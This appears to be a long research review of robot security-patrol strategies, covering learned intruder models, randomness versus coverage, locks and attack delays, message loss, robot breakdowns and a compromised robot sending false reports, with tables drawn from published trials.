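Five minutes is very little time for this attacker, because each label takes τ seconds to arrive. The table shows how many seconds of observations have labels halfway through the horizon, the earliest the attacker can arm.

| | τ = 30 s | τ = 90 s | τ = 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 300 s | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| *T* = 1,200 s | 570 | 510 | 420 |
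| *T* = 3,600 s | 1,770 | 1,710 | 1,620 |

The zero points to a problem with the published description. When *T* is 300 seconds and τ is 180, an attack has to start by 120 seconds to finish in time. But under the rule, the attacker can't arm before 150 seconds, and the first label arrives only at 180. Under that description, the attacker should fail every time in this setting.

The attacker evidently had some successes with the longest attacks at five minutes. Without them, it would have needed to average 90% with the two shorter attack durations to reach its 60% average. Across all horizons, it managed 88% with 30-second attacks and 69% with 90-second ones. The program that Ward and colleagues ran must therefore differ from the description, perhaps by letting an attack that starts before *T* finish after it. The probabilistic attacker used the same arming rule in this trial, so the same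 doubt applies to it. The results at twenty minutes and an hour don't have this problem and are safer to rely on.

### Why the older attacker lost its edge

After six hours of learning, the probabilistic attacker clearly did better than the random one. That lead almost disappeared in the 2025 trial, and at five minutes the probabilistic attacker did 6 points worse than the random one. With 3,000 recordings, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance unless recordings from the same long run are very similar. Bad forecasts can be worse than none because they can steer the attacker towards the wrong locations.

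The most obvious reason is lack of data. An attacker that arms halfway through a one-hour horizon has watched for 30 minutes, a twelfth of the six hours that Ward and colleagues recommend. With a five-minute horizon, it has watched for two and a half minutes, or 1/144 of the recommended time.

The probabilistic attacker also has more to learn from the same data. It learns a separate function for each point to estimate the chance of success, then estimates how often each state of the patrol occurs. A point at the end of a quiet corridor may get only one or two visits in ten minutes, hardly enough to learn anything about it from those visits alone. The TCML attacker can apply what it has learned at busier points to this one, because the points share *D*<sub>0</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub>.

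Choosing among discrete "attack states" makes the shortage of labelled data worse. If an attacker sorted idleness, distance and approach speed into five bands each, there would be 125 states for each point. One minute of labelled data could cover at most 60 of them, and would probably cover far fewer because a patrol changes little from one second to the next. The TCML network doesn't use bands, so each observation also affects its forecasts for similar situations that aren't in the data.

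The 2024 results fit this explanation. In those tests the probabilistic attacker had six-hour logs and succeeded against DTAP in about 62% of scenarios, compared with 41% in 2025. The maps, team sizes and time limits also differed, so the gap can't all be due to learning time.

Ward and colleagues attribute the TCML attacker's efficiency to its light architecture and strong regularisation. They don't report tests with individual parts removed, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The attacker's use of recent history, which the older attacker's inputs include only through idleness and speed, might matter as much. Anyone building a faster learner would need to know which of these explains the advantage.

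### The gap to full knowledge

After an hour, the TCML attacker succeeded 76% of the time and the full-knowledge attacker 97%. No real attacker could close all of this 21-point gap, however well it learned.

Suppose a robot at a junction picks one of two doors at random and then returns to the junction, and an attack succeeds only at the door it didn't pick. An attacker who has learned everything about the robot but can't foresee its random choices wins only half the time. Agmon and colleagues had this kind of attacker in mind for perimeters. The full-knowledge attacker in this trial does foresee random choices, so it always wins.

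Predicting the robots' movements helps an attacker even against DTAP, CBLS and ER, which make no random choices. In 2024, Ward and colleagues wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated attacker could in principle achieve perfect performance against deterministic strategies. But they also noted that ROS Patrolling Sim is noisy enough for robots to follow different paths in repeated runs from identical starting conditions. A small delay can change which robot reaches a junction first, and its teammates then choose different points. An attacker with a copy of the program could probably predict the next half-minute well, but the next three minutes less reliably.

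Very little of the gap comes from the full-knowledge attacker's ability to strike in the first half of the horizon, which the TCML attacker spends watching. With a 20-minute horizon, the second half alone leaves more time to start an attack than an entire five-minute horizon, and 94% of the five-minute scenarios had an opening. Over the full 20 minutes, 96% had one, so starting late accounts for at most about two percentage points of the gap.

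Only 3% of scenarios had no opening within an hour. In the other scenarios where the TCML attacker failed, there was an opening, but the attacker missed or misjudged it. A designer can treat 76% as the least that a capable attacker with the same view could achieve in these tests, and 97% as the most that any attacker could.

A different attacker could narrow that range. It would have a copy of the patrol program but wouldn't know the robots' future movements. Before each possible attack, it would simulate the patrol many times from the robots' current positions and count how often each point stayed unvisited for τ seconds. The gap in performance between TCML and this attacker would show roughly how much TCML could still learn, and the remaining gap between this attacker and one with full knowledge would be due to chance. None of the five attackers in the trial works this way.

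### Where the attacker stops improving

In their initial testing, Ward and colleagues found that the TCML attacker did not improve significantly with more than 3,600 seconds of observation. They attribute this to having designed it for short horizons, and expect that a more complex or differently tuned network could do better with more time. The levelling-off is therefore a limit of this attacker, and watching a patrol for more than an hour could still reveal more about it. An employee who works in the building for months could collect far more data than this network can use. Since the 2025 trial stops at an hour, it also doesn't show whether TCML would still beat the probabilistic attacker after six hours of observation.

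Starting from random weights probably makes the attacker weaker than a real one would be, particularly over five minutes. Ward and colleagues ruled out earlier training to show that the method can cope with unfamiliar maps and strategies. But *D*<sub>0</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub> don't depend on the number of points, so an attacker could train them beforehand on simulated patrols in other buildings, then train only the last layer on site. Published strategies and an open simulator would make this early training easy, and a designer can test a patrol against an attacker trained the same way.

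The TCML attacker strikes only when it forecasts success, which presumably means an output above 0.5. It follows this rule even in the last second of a trial, when attacking can't hurt its score because inaction also counts as failure. If its best forecast in that second were 40%, it would not attack and would fail. If one scenario in ten ended that way, and the forecasts were accurate, attacking anyway would raise its overall success rate by four percentage points.

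Earlier in the scenario, the same threshold may be too low. Suppose the network forecasts a 55% chance of success now, but there is an 80% chance that an opening with a 90% chance of success will appear before time runs out. Waiting then gives the attacker a 72% chance of success, even if no other opportunity appears. A threshold that started high and fell towards zero would suit the trial's scoring better.

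A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes more sense for an attacker who would lose as much from being caught as they would gain from succeeding. Ward and colleagues say that a separate penalty for failure would be very easy to add, but that its size depends on the site. They report only overall success rates, so their results don't show how often the robots caught the attacker and how often the attacker never attacked. That difference would matter to a guard estimating how many alarms to expect.

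## Does unpredictability protect a patrol, or does coverage matter more?

The TCML attacker succeeds by learning a patrol's movement patterns, so one possible defence is to have the robots move at random, so that nobody can time their visits. The other defence is coverage, which means visiting every point so often that an attacker has few openings. The two conflict because random movement leaves some long gaps between visits, while a robot that always heads for the most neglected point is easier to predict.

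Randomness makes a patrol harder to time, and it also gives the designer more control over how often the robot visits each point. Duan and Bullo (2020) point out in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* that a fixed route can't always visit points in the proportions a designer wants. A designer can tune a random patrol to visit a vault three times as often as a storeroom, for example.

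The drawback of randomness is easiest to see at a single door that robots visit once a minute on average. Suppose one patrol leaves exactly 60 seconds between visits, while another makes the gaps as hard to guess as that average allows. Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, cite a standard result that these hardest-to-guess gaps follow a geometric distribution. The chance of a visit in the next second is then always 1 in 60, however long ago the last visit was, so someone who has watched the door for an hour can predict the next visit no better than someone who has just arrived.

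| | A visit every 60 seconds | A 1-in-60 chance of a visit each second |
|---|---|---|
| Mean idleness | 30 s | about 60 s |
| 45-second attack, random start | 25% | 47% |
| 45-second attack, started just after a visit | 100% | 47% |
| 75-second attack, any start | 0% | 28% |

Against 45-second attacks, the random patrol is better if more than about 30% of attackers know when to strike. Against 75-second attacks, the random patrol is worse whatever the attackers know, because the regular patrol never leaves the door unvisited for that long. Agmon and colleagues also found that random turns help perimeter patrols only within a certain range of attack durations.

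Randomness helps even less when harm builds up for as long as the attack lasts, as in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*. Suppose an intruder plants an eavesdropping device at the door, and the next robot to visit always finds it. If the intruder plants it just after a visit, it works for an average of 60 seconds under either patrol. If the intruder plants it at a random moment, it works for an average of 30 seconds under the regular patrol and 60 under the random one.

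### The random patrol let in the most attackers

The TCML trial compared three strategies designed for coverage with one that chooses at random. Averaged over maps, team sizes, attack durations and time horizons, the attackers succeeded this often:

| Strategy | Random attacker | Deterministic attacker | TCML attacker | TCML's lead over the random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42% | 57% | 64% | 22 points |
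| ER | 52% | 42% | 66% | 14 points |
| CBLS | 57% | 25% | 71% | 14 points |
| RAND | 60% | 25% | 74% | 14 points |

RAND did worst against the TCML attacker. With 750 recordings per strategy, the ten-point gap between RAND and DTAP is too large to be explained by chance. The gaps between DTAP and ER, and between CBLS and RAND, are small enough that the order within each pair could be due to chance.

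The four strategies rank in the same order against the random attacker, which tests only coverage, as against the TCML attacker. The TCML attacker's lead over the random attacker was the same against RAND, ER and CBLS, but it should have been smallest against RAND if random choices gave much protection against learning. The lead was largest against DTAP. This may mean that DTAP is the easiest to predict, although the random attacker's low success rate there also left more room for improvement. DTAP still performed best because it left so few openings.

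Ward and colleagues attribute RAND's result to its poor coverage. An attacker can't learn to predict random choices, but RAND can leave large areas unvisited for long periods with no robot nearby, and both learning attackers exploited that. A robot 40 metres away, moving at half a metre per second, needs at least 80 seconds to arrive, so it can't stop a 30-second attack whichever way it turns. The TCML attacker receives every robot's position, so it can identify such moments without predicting where any robot will go next.

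The map makes this worse. A single robot that picks among neighbouring points at random visits each point in proportion to the number of routes that meet there. On Cumberland, which has 44 edges, it returns to a dead end once every 88 moves on average. A fixed route would return there almost as rarely, since a closed walk through all 40 points needs at most 78 moves, but the random robot's visits are unevenly spaced. If the dead end opens onto a corridor, the robot turns straight back half the time and returns after two moves, so the other gaps must average 174 moves.

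DTAP's preference for neglected points gives it good coverage but also makes it vulnerable to the deterministic attacker. A point that a robot has just left has almost no idleness, so the robot has little reason to go back, and an attacker who starts there at once is likely to have time to finish. Immediate returns protected RAND and CBLS from this attacker but used up visits that other points needed. The TCML attacker was still the most successful of the four realistic attackers against every strategy, including DTAP, so a designer preparing for the strongest of them would choose DTAP or ER.

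Ward and colleagues conclude that future strategies designed to defeat intelligent attackers must give at least some weight to efficient coverage, even at the expense of unpredictability. That follows from their results, but the results don't show that a patrol should avoid randomness, since the trial included only one random strategy and it also had the worst coverage.

### Robots and locks mattered more than strategy

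The choice of strategy made less difference to the TCML attacker than the size of the team or the time an attack took:

| Change | TCML attacker's success |
|---|---|
| From 1 robot to 12 | 91% → 44% |
| From a 30-second attack to a 180-second attack | 88% → 49% |
| From the "DIAG floor 1" map to the "Example" map | 74% → 62% |
| From RAND to DTAP | 74% → 64% |

Using twelve times as many robots is a much bigger change than switching programs, so these ranges aren't directly comparable. Smaller changes allow a better comparison. The attacker succeeded 83% of the time against two robots, 70% against four and 55% against eight. A strategy that lowers the attacker's success rate by ten points therefore helps a team of four about as much as adding two or three robots. It also helps about as much as making a 90-second attack take 40 seconds longer, since increasing the time from 90 to 180 seconds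 cut the attacker's success rate from 69% to 49%. Software costs far less than robots, so a designer should still choose the strategy carefully, but a better strategy won't make up for having far too few robots.

Extra robots also help only if the strategy can use them. In the 2024 simulations by Ward and colleagues, going from eight robots to twelve on "DIAG floor 1" raised DTAP's mean idleness from 45.5 to 55.3 seconds and its mean-maximum idleness from 294 to 660 seconds. With MNS, the three-neuron strategy, mean idleness fell from 44.3 to 30.9 seconds. DTAP had the best average in the 2025 trial, but it could still have done poorly with large teams on particular maps. It is therefore worth simulating a larger team before buying more robots.

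A designer can lengthen the attack duration τ without changing the robots, by fitting stronger locks, barriers or safes. The delay only helps if the attacker has to spend it where a robot would notice them. A lock on the server-room door adds to τ if the attacker must stand in a patrolled corridor to pick it. A fence outside the patrolled area may delay the attacker just as long without giving the robots any more time to detect them.

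John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, treat physical delay as a budget to spend together with the patrol. Their model has one robot, which takes one time step to travel between neighbouring points, and an all-knowing attacker, who needs τ<sub>*i*</sub> steps at point *i*. If the robot makes a share π<sub>*i*</sub> of its visits to that point, the probability μ of catching the attacker obeys

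μ ≤ min<sub>*i*</sub> π<sub>*i*</sub>τ<sub>*i*</sub>

If a patrol visits 40 points equally often and an attack takes ten steps, the patrol can't guarantee more than a 10/40, or 25%, chance of catching the attacker, however it randomises its route. Locks that double the attack time raise this limit to 50%.

As on a perimeter, randomness can help only if the attack duration falls between two limits. Here the lower limit is the time the robot needs to reach the attacked point from the furthest part of the site, and the upper limit is the time it needs to complete a closed tour. Better locks can make an attack take longer than the upper limit, so that a fixed tour catches every attacker.

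Where to put the locks depends on the layout. If the robot can go directly from any point to any other, John and colleagues prove that spreading the delay as evenly as possible is best for the type of patrol they consider. In another example, three points on one side connect only to two points on the other, and the designer has 20 steps of delay to distribute. If each point gets four steps, the robot catches the attacker 55.6% of the time. The best arrangement gives the three points six, four and four steps, and the two points four and two, which raises the figure to 60.1%. Delay is worth more on the larger side because the robot has to divide its visits among more points there. The model assumes that a minute of delay costs the same everywhere, which is unlikely in a real building.

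### Better coverage from three neurons

SUNS and MNS are evidence of how far coverage alone can go. When a robot using SUNS reaches a point, it scores each neighbouring point and drives to the one with the highest score, ignoring any that a teammate has announced. If teammates have announced all of them, it goes to the highest-scoring one anyway. The score is the sum of two parts, each from a very small neural network. One network uses the point's idleness and its distance from the robot, and the other uses the points next to it and the lengths of the routes between them.

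Ward and colleagues trained the scoring network on a single simulated robot, which earned a reward at each point it reached in proportion to that point's idleness. They trained 30 copies from different random starting weights on ten randomly generated graphs, then kept the copy that did best on ten other graphs. Training involved no teammates or attacker. They added the rule about announced points afterwards, and it is the only means of coordination.

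In tests of SUNS, removing the part that looks at surrounding points made little difference. Cutting the remaining network down to three neurons also had only a small effect, and this smaller version became MNS. Apart from its scoring function, MNS is much like SEBS, which divides idleness by distance. The small trained network evidently weighs idleness and distance better than a simple ratio.

They tested both against the probabilistic attacker with teams of one to twelve robots on four maps:

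| Strategy | Relative mean idleness (1 is ideal) | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MNS | 1.07 | 42.4% |
| SUNS | 1.10 | 41.7% |
| DTAP | 1.26 | 37.8% |
| SEBS | 1.19 | 37.5% |
| CBLS | 4.10 | 22.0% |

MNS and SUNS both did better than the older strategies, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The strategies rank in the same order for security as for idleness, apart from the near-tie between DTAP and SEBS. Mean idleness correctly identified the best and worst strategies here, though it can mislead when two patrols are close.

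The relationship between idleness and attacks stopped is far from proportional. CBLS had almost four times the relative mean idleness of MNS but still stopped about half as many attacks. An attack that fits within a gap between visits already succeeds, so lengthening the gap only gives the attacker more moments to choose from. For the same reason, reducing idleness by a few per cent does little for security if most gaps remain longer than τ.

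Ward and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer openings. They caution that SUNS and MNS are both deterministic, so a good enough attacker could predict them. Even against the probabilistic attacker, the best strategy stopped no more than half the attacks. The later TCML trial didn't include SUNS or MNS, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain against an attacker that learns faster.

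### Randomness designed to be hard to time

RAND makes the robot's route random, but someone watching a door cares about the time until the next visit. Suppose a robot in a lobby chooses at random between two rooms, each 20 seconds away, and then comes back. Anyone in the lobby can see that it returns every 40 seconds, whichever room it chooses.

The work on return-time entropy by Duan and colleagues addresses this directly. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the time between leaving point *i* and returning to it, its entropy is

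*H*(*T<sub>i</sub>*) = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*T<sub>i</sub>* = *k*) log P(*T<sub>i</sub>* = *k*)

The return-time entropy of the whole patrol is the average of the entropies at each point, weighted by how often the robot visits that point. A program adjusts the probabilities of moving between points to maximize this average, while keeping each point's share of visits at the level the designer set.

Maximising return-time entropy gives a faster patrol than maximising the randomness of the route. On a four-by-four grid, a robot with the most random route took about 31 steps on average to reach a given point. A robot with the highest return-time entropy took about 16, and the fastest patrol that the search found took 10. The most random route seems to be slower because the robot often doubles back, while the patrol with high return-time entropy follows a general direction around the grid.

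Unpredictability slowed the patrol more on a map of twelve San Francisco intersections, with driving times between them. The patrol with high return-time entropy took an average of 64 minutes to reach an intersection, compared with 24 for the fastest patrol. But guessing the high-entropy patrol's return time was about as hard as picking the right one of 150 equally likely times, compared with one of 12 for the fastest patrol.

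Duan and colleagues tested these patrols against an attacker who watches one point, learns how long the robot tends to stay away, and attacks when the chance of success is highest. On both maps, the patrol with high return-time entropy caught this attacker more often than the fast patrol did when attacks were short or moderately long. The researchers don't claim an advantage for long attacks, where a fast patrol has time to arrive even if the attacker knows its patterns.

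In *RoSSO*, John, Hughes and colleagues (2023) compared both approaches with a third on the same San Francisco map. The third was a random patrol that the RoSSO program designed specifically to catch an all-knowing attacker. Each attack lasted nine minutes, the shortest time that gave the robot any guaranteed chance of arriving.

| Patrol designed for | Average time to reach an intersection | Return-time entropy | Chance of catching the all-knowing attacker |
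|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 21 min | 2.10 | almost 0% |
| Unpredictable returns | 58 min | 5.13 | 2.0% |
| Catching this attacker | 49 min | 4.71 | 9.8% |

The fast patrol was so regular that the attacker could almost always find a safe moment. Compared with the most unpredictable patrol, the patrol designed against the attacker had about 8% less entropy, reached intersections 16% sooner, and caught the attacker five times as often. This is better evidence than the RAND result about how to combine unpredictability and coverage, because the program optimised all three patrols and they faced the same attacker.

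The absolute figures are low because one car was guarding twelve intersections that were up to nine minutes apart. Redistributing the same total attack time among the intersections, so that attacks took between 6 and 11 minutes, raised the best figure only to 10.2%. That fits the TCML trial, where a good strategy helped little when teams were small and attacks were short.

Most of this research concerns a single robot. Duan and Bullo describe the design of random strategies for whole teams as an open problem. John and colleagues designed them for two and three robots that move independently, though the calculation took an average of 174 seconds for three robots and 3 seconds for one. The program had no instruction to divide up the map, but each robot's patrol concentrated on its own group of intersections. Ward and colleagues found that robots using good decentralised strategies also tend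 to keep to separate areas, which shift slowly over time. Dividing the work seems useful whether or not the robots move at random within their areas.

### Slowing down at random

A robot can also be unpredictable in how long it takes to travel. In *Balancing Unpredictability and Coverage in Adversarial Patrolling Settings*, Basilico and Carpin propose a patrol called Delta. A single robot picks its next point at random and adds a random delay, between zero and a maximum Δ, to the time it needs to get there.

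Delta doesn't treat all points equally. If point *i* has value *v<sub>i</sub>* and an attack there takes time τ<sub>*i*</sub>, its share of the robot's visits is

π<sub>*i*</sub> = (*v<sub>i</sub>*/τ<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*v<sub>j</sub>*/τ<sub>*j*</sub>)

If the server room is worth 10, nine storerooms are worth 1 each, and all take equally long to attack, the server room gets 53% of visits. If a better lock triples the attack time there, its share drops to 27% and the storerooms get the rest, so the lock helps protect them too.

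The robot can also leave a point and come straight back. Without that option, it has to travel at least to the nearest other point and back, so an attack that starts as the robot leaves is certain to succeed if it takes less time than that trip. The deterministic attacker found this weakness in DTAP. Delta sometimes returns very quickly, so the same attack is no longer certain to succeed.

Basilico and Carpin tested Delta against an observer who sees only one point and forecasts the next gap by finding the most similar past sequence, much like the statistical attacker of Sak and colleagues. They compared Delta with a patrol that usually picks the best point by value, attack time, idleness and distance, but picks at random with probability ε. In the case they present in detail, Delta protected more value, and raising ε improved the other patrol only slightly.

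When ε was 1, the two patrols were about equally hard to forecast, because past gaps were almost useless for predicting future ones in either. Delta still protected more. It kept visiting the important points more often, while the other patrol ignored the points' value at that setting. Even in a test designed around unpredictability, part of Delta's advantage seems to have come from better coverage of the important points.

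Under Delta, past gaps between visits don't help an attacker predict the next one. This is true of any single robot that moves between points with fixed probabilities, because its next move depends only on where it is. But an attacker can still use the length of the current gap. In the server-room example with equal attack times, Delta sends the robot straight back to the server room 91% of the time. If the robot hasn't returned after Δ, it must have gone to a storeroom, and it will make ten more moves on average before it comes back. An attacker who waits for Δ to pass before striking has a much better chance than one who strikes immediately. The observer in the test didn't wait like this, but the one that Duan and colleagues modelled would.

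Basilico and Carpin also warn that Delta doesn't necessarily work against an attacker who can see the robot's whole route, as the TCML attacker can. If the attacker sees the robot slow down far from the server room, the delay only gives them more time to attack. Random delays therefore suit sites where outsiders can see little of the patrol, such as a building with one public lobby, and are riskier where someone could access the security cameras or the robots' position data.

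### A fairer test of randomness

RAND is a poor substitute for any of these designs. It ignores how long points have gone unvisited, how far away they are and how much they matter, and nobody has tuned its probabilities for a particular building. Its result shows that unpredictable movement can't make up for poor coverage. Testing whether randomness helps a patrol that already has good coverage would require comparing two patrols with similar coverage, only one of which makes random choices.

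Researchers could start with MNS by letting a robot choose at random among the neighbouring points that score within, say, 10% of the highest, instead of always going to the highest. The robot would then never go to a point that a robot has just visited while a neglected one was nearby, as it could in the ε test. Researchers could measure how much idleness this adds and run the TCML attacker against both versions. On a sparse map like Cumberland, a robot in a corridor often has only one sensible way to go, so the random version might behave almost exactly like the original.

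The answer would depend on the attacker. The TCML attacker starts with no knowledge of the patrol and has at most an hour, so it probably can't exploit all the regularity of a deterministic patrol, and a test against it alone would undervalue randomness. An attacker with a copy of the patrol program could exploit much more of that regularity but still couldn't foresee a random choice. If the random version of MNS did no better against that attacker either, the case for keeping the patrol deterministic would be much stronger.

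## What happens when robots are lost, cut off or turned against their team?

The tests of coverage and unpredictability all used teams in good working order. In practice, messages can fail to arrive, robots can break down, and an attacker can take over a robot and use it to mislead the others. Researchers have simulated each of these problems and proposed defences, but they tested some only on tasks other than patrol.

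### Lost messages

Robots that miss their teammates' messages have outdated idleness figures and may head for the same point. Ward and colleagues measured how much this harms SUNS and MNS by making every robot in MAGESim ignore a random share of its incoming messages. They included SEBS for comparison because earlier tests had shown it copes well with failing communications.

The table shows mean idleness as a multiple of its value with no lost messages. Each range covers the three strategies, which hardly differed.

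| Messages lost | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.03–1.05 | 1.05–1.06 | 1.09–1.11 | 1.13–1.17 |
| 50% | 1.05–1.09 | 1.13–1.14 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.31–1.36 |
| 75% | 1.10–1.15 | 1.26–1.28 | 1.49–1.56 | 1.67–1.79 |
| 90% | 1.17–1.23 | 1.47–1.50 | 1.96–2.04 | 2.40–2.51 |
| 100% | 1.25–1.29 | 1.68–1.71 | 2.23–2.29 | 2.65–2.87 |

Averaged over all team sizes, idleness rose by about 20% when half the messages failed and roughly doubled when all of them did. Idleness grows slowly at first because later messages make up for earlier ones that were lost. A robot that misses half of its messages has a 12.5% chance of knowing nothing about its teammates' last three visits to a point, and the chance rises to 73% if it misses 90% of them.

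Larger teams suffer more because each robot makes a smaller share of the visits itself and needs messages to know about the rest. A robot makes about half of all visits in a team of two, but only about one in twelve in a team of twelve. Ward and colleagues add that larger teams also rely on messages to keep robots out of each other's way. MAGESim doesn't simulate collisions, so the figures leave out their effect, and a physical team might do worse.

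Without messages, each robot patrols as if it were alone. If *n* robots share one fixed tour but start at random places on it, their mean idleness is 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times as high as with even spacing. That is 1.33 times for two robots and 1.85 for twelve, and it never reaches 2. The silent teams of two did slightly better than that, but the silent teams of twelve did much worse. The larger teams may have done worse because all the robots follow the same deterministic rule, so robots that start close together may keep taking similar routes. If so, a little randomness might help a team that has lost contact, even if it doesn't help one that can communicate.

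Twelve robots that cannot communicate may patrol about as well as four that can. In the more realistic ROS Patrolling Sim, MNS had a mean idleness of 26 seconds on Cumberland with twelve robots and 70.5 seconds with four. If losing all messages multiplies the twelve-robot figure by 2.65, it rises to 69 seconds. This estimate is rough because the multiplier is an average over four maps in a different simulator.

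Deliberate jamming is likely to do more harm than random loss of the same amount. Random loss is spread evenly across robots and time, so the next message usually makes up for a lost one. A jammer could concentrate a 10 per cent loss over an hour into six minutes of complete silence, long enough for a 180-second attack. Jamming could also affect one part of a building more than the rest. Missing reports make points there look more neglected than they are, so robots would tend to visit them unnecessarily and visit other areas too little. Ward and colleagues tested only random loss and measured only idleness, so their results don't show how much either kind of loss would help an attacker.

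#### Reporting back to a base station

Operators also stop receiving reports from robots that lose contact. The algorithm of Kobayashi and colleagues has robots balance patrolling against getting back in touch with a base station. Each robot has a "report priority" that rises for every second it spends out of contact, up to a maximum. The robot favours places far from the base when this priority is low and places close to the base when it is high, so it continues patrolling on its way to report.

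Robots can also pass on the duty to report. When two robots meet, the one that contacted the base more recently takes over part of the other's reporting priority, and the other robot's priority drops to zero. This tends to keep the first robot near the base and send the second one away again. Some robots end up as reporters and others as explorers, although no one assigns these roles.

Kobayashi and colleagues simulated up to 14 robots patrolling a 600 by 600 metre open field, with a radio range of 180 metres. Mean idleness was 20–30% lower than under DTAP, and worst idleness 15–20% lower. Information reached the base with about 5% less delay on average, and about 30% less in the worst case, than under an algorithm that keeps the robots in continuous contact with the base.

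Cutting the amount of information in each exchange to one fiftieth raised idleness by less than 10% and the average delay at the base by 15% in the largest team. Idleness barely changed in smaller teams. This is a gentler test than losing messages, because the robots still exchanged their most recent records every second they were in range. The field also had no walls to block radio signals and no attacker.

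### Lost robots

If a team shares its work perfectly, losing one of *m* robots should raise average idleness by a factor of *m*/(*m* − 1), which is an increase of 20% for a team of six and 100% for a team of two. The hard part is sharing out the missing robot's work quickly, without leaving part of the site unwatched.

In *Attrition-Aware Adaptation for Multi-Agent Patrolling*, Goeckner, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a method that needs only one message for each robot lost. Their Adaptive Heuristic-based Patrolling Algorithm (AHPA) assigns each point to the robot whose starting position is closest in travel time, which divides the area into Voronoi regions. Each robot then plans a tour of its region by repeatedly choosing the nearest unvisited point.

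When a robot breaks down, the others repeat the calculation without it. They all use the same map and starting positions, so they reach the same answer without negotiating. If the robots are equally fast, only the lost robot's neighbours need new tours. Every point that belonged to a working robot is still closest to that robot's start. Each of the lost robot's points goes to the robot with the next-closest start. The shortest path from the point to that start passes directly from the lost robot's region into the new owner's, so the two robots must be neighbours.

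Suppose four robots patrol a 40-metre corridor at half a metre per second, starting at 5, 15, 25 and 35 metres. Each drives up and down a 10-metre stretch, so the ends of the stretch go up to 40 seconds between visits. If the robot at 15 metres breaks down, its two neighbours each take over half of its stretch. Each neighbour now covers 15 metres, so the longest gap between visits rises to 60 seconds. The robot at 35 metres carries on as before.

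If all three shared the corridor equally, the longest wait would be about 53 seconds, so a 55-second attack would always fail. Under AHPA's division, the same attack could succeed at the ends of the longer stretches. Changing as few tours as possible therefore reduces security. Goeckner and colleagues chose this approach partly with human patrols in mind, since people get confused when everyone's assignment changes at once.

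They also derive *m*/(*m* − 1) as an approximate limit on how much idleness rises after a loss, but it is better treated as a rule of thumb because it comes from comparing two worst-case guarantees with unspecified constants. It also applies to the average over the whole site, while the extra work falls entirely on the neighbours.

Goeckner and colleagues simulated six robots patrolling Cumberland for 30 minutes, removing one at random after 300 seconds and another after 1,300. AHPA recovered no faster than DTAP, CBLS or two simpler strategies, but it needed far fewer messages. In runs without losses, it had the lowest average idleness of the five. Each result is an average of only three runs.

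The physical tests used TurtleBot3 robots, a small wheeled model common in research, in an empty conference room with 18 points. AHPA again did best and stayed stable throughout. Average idleness approached 252 seconds under DTAP and 216 under DTA-Greedy, a simpler related method. Goeckner and colleagues attribute this to robots colliding and blocking each other. Each test lasted only 300 seconds, which left time for hardly any visits to many of the points, and ended when the first loss would have occurred in the simulation. The physical results therefore seem to show the benefit of separate regions but provide little evidence about recovery.

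Strategies that choose each destination along the way don't need a new plan after a loss. Kobayashi and colleagues ran each case only once, disabling a fifth of their robots for 12 simulated hours, and found that idleness, adjusted for the number of robots still working, stayed about the same. With nine patrolling robots, losing two would therefore raise actual idleness by about 29%.

#### Noticing the loss

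AHPA relies on the remaining robots learning about a loss immediately. Goeckner and colleagues assume that a robot can lose its ability to move but not its ability to communicate, so it can announce its own breakdown. That assumption is reasonable for a broken wheel but poor when an attacker switches a robot off or destroys its radio. The attacker would then know about the unguarded region before the team did.

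Scheduled meetings, like those Santhirasegaram and colleagues added to their fixed regions, would reveal the loss after a delay. Goeckner and colleagues suggest that neighbours could watch for it themselves, since only they have to react. A single announcement is also easy to miss. If half of all messages fail at random, two neighbours have a one in four chance of both receiving it, and a neighbour that misses it won't take over its share. Repeating the announcement would easily fix this.

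AHPA has not been tested against simulated attackers. Its tours repeat exactly, so an attacker could easily time them. The change to new tours follows a known rule, and on a perimeter, that kind of predictable change gave a well-informed attacker a second chance. AHPA also treats every announcement as true, so a false report of a breakdown would send two robots to cover for one that is working normally.

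### One robot that lies

A compromised robot can do more damage than a broken one because its teammates keep acting on what it tells them. In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a three-stage method for automatically searching for harmful false messages. They assume that an attacker fully controls one robot and can change anything it sends.

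Deng and colleagues state the team's requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that have to hold over time. For example, a robot's distance from obstacles, *d*(*t*), must always stay above a safe minimum *d<sub>s</sub>*, and a robot must reach its goal before a deadline *T*. For each requirement, a margin measures how comfortably a simulated run met it. If the minimum distance is 0.3 metres and the robot never came closer than 0.5, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the robot broke the requirement.

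They run the system in simulation and record which parts of its software send messages to which others. They keep only the messages that leave the compromised robot, which makes the search much smaller. These messages fall into six types: position and speed, status, maps, bids for tasks, the tasks themselves, and planned paths.

The program drops a message or replaces its contents with another valid value, then reruns the simulation. If the margin shrinks, it keeps the change and looks for another that shrinks the margin further. It continues until the robots break a requirement or time runs out. The margin makes this search efficient because the program can use it to measure progress towards a failure before one occurs.

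Deng and colleagues illustrate the danger with a surveillance task. A control station gives each of three robots a series of checkpoints. One robot falsely reports that it has passed some of them. The station accepts the report and gives the other two robots new routes that omit those checkpoints, so no robot visits them.

In a continuous patrol, a single false report would do less lasting harm, because the point's recorded idleness would start rising again from zero. If robots normally visit a point every 60 seconds and a false report arrives after 50, they might leave it unvisited for 110 seconds, which could be long enough for one attack. To keep the point unwatched, though, the compromised robot would have to go on sending false reports, giving the others more chances to notice.

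#### How much damage one robot did

Deng and colleagues simulated five multi-robot tasks. The closest to patrol was a navigation task, in which a station sent robots to a series of places to watch over a site. In another, the robots explored and mapped an unknown building. The table shows how much longer each task took when one robot did nothing, and when one robot misled the station about its position or status to influence which robot got which job.

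| | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one robot idle | +26.1% | +23.0% | +11.5% |
| Navigation, one robot lying | never finished | never finished | never finished |
| Exploration, one robot idle | +18.2% | +12.9% | +4.2% |
| Exploration, one robot lying | +55.5% | +36.4% | +30.8% |

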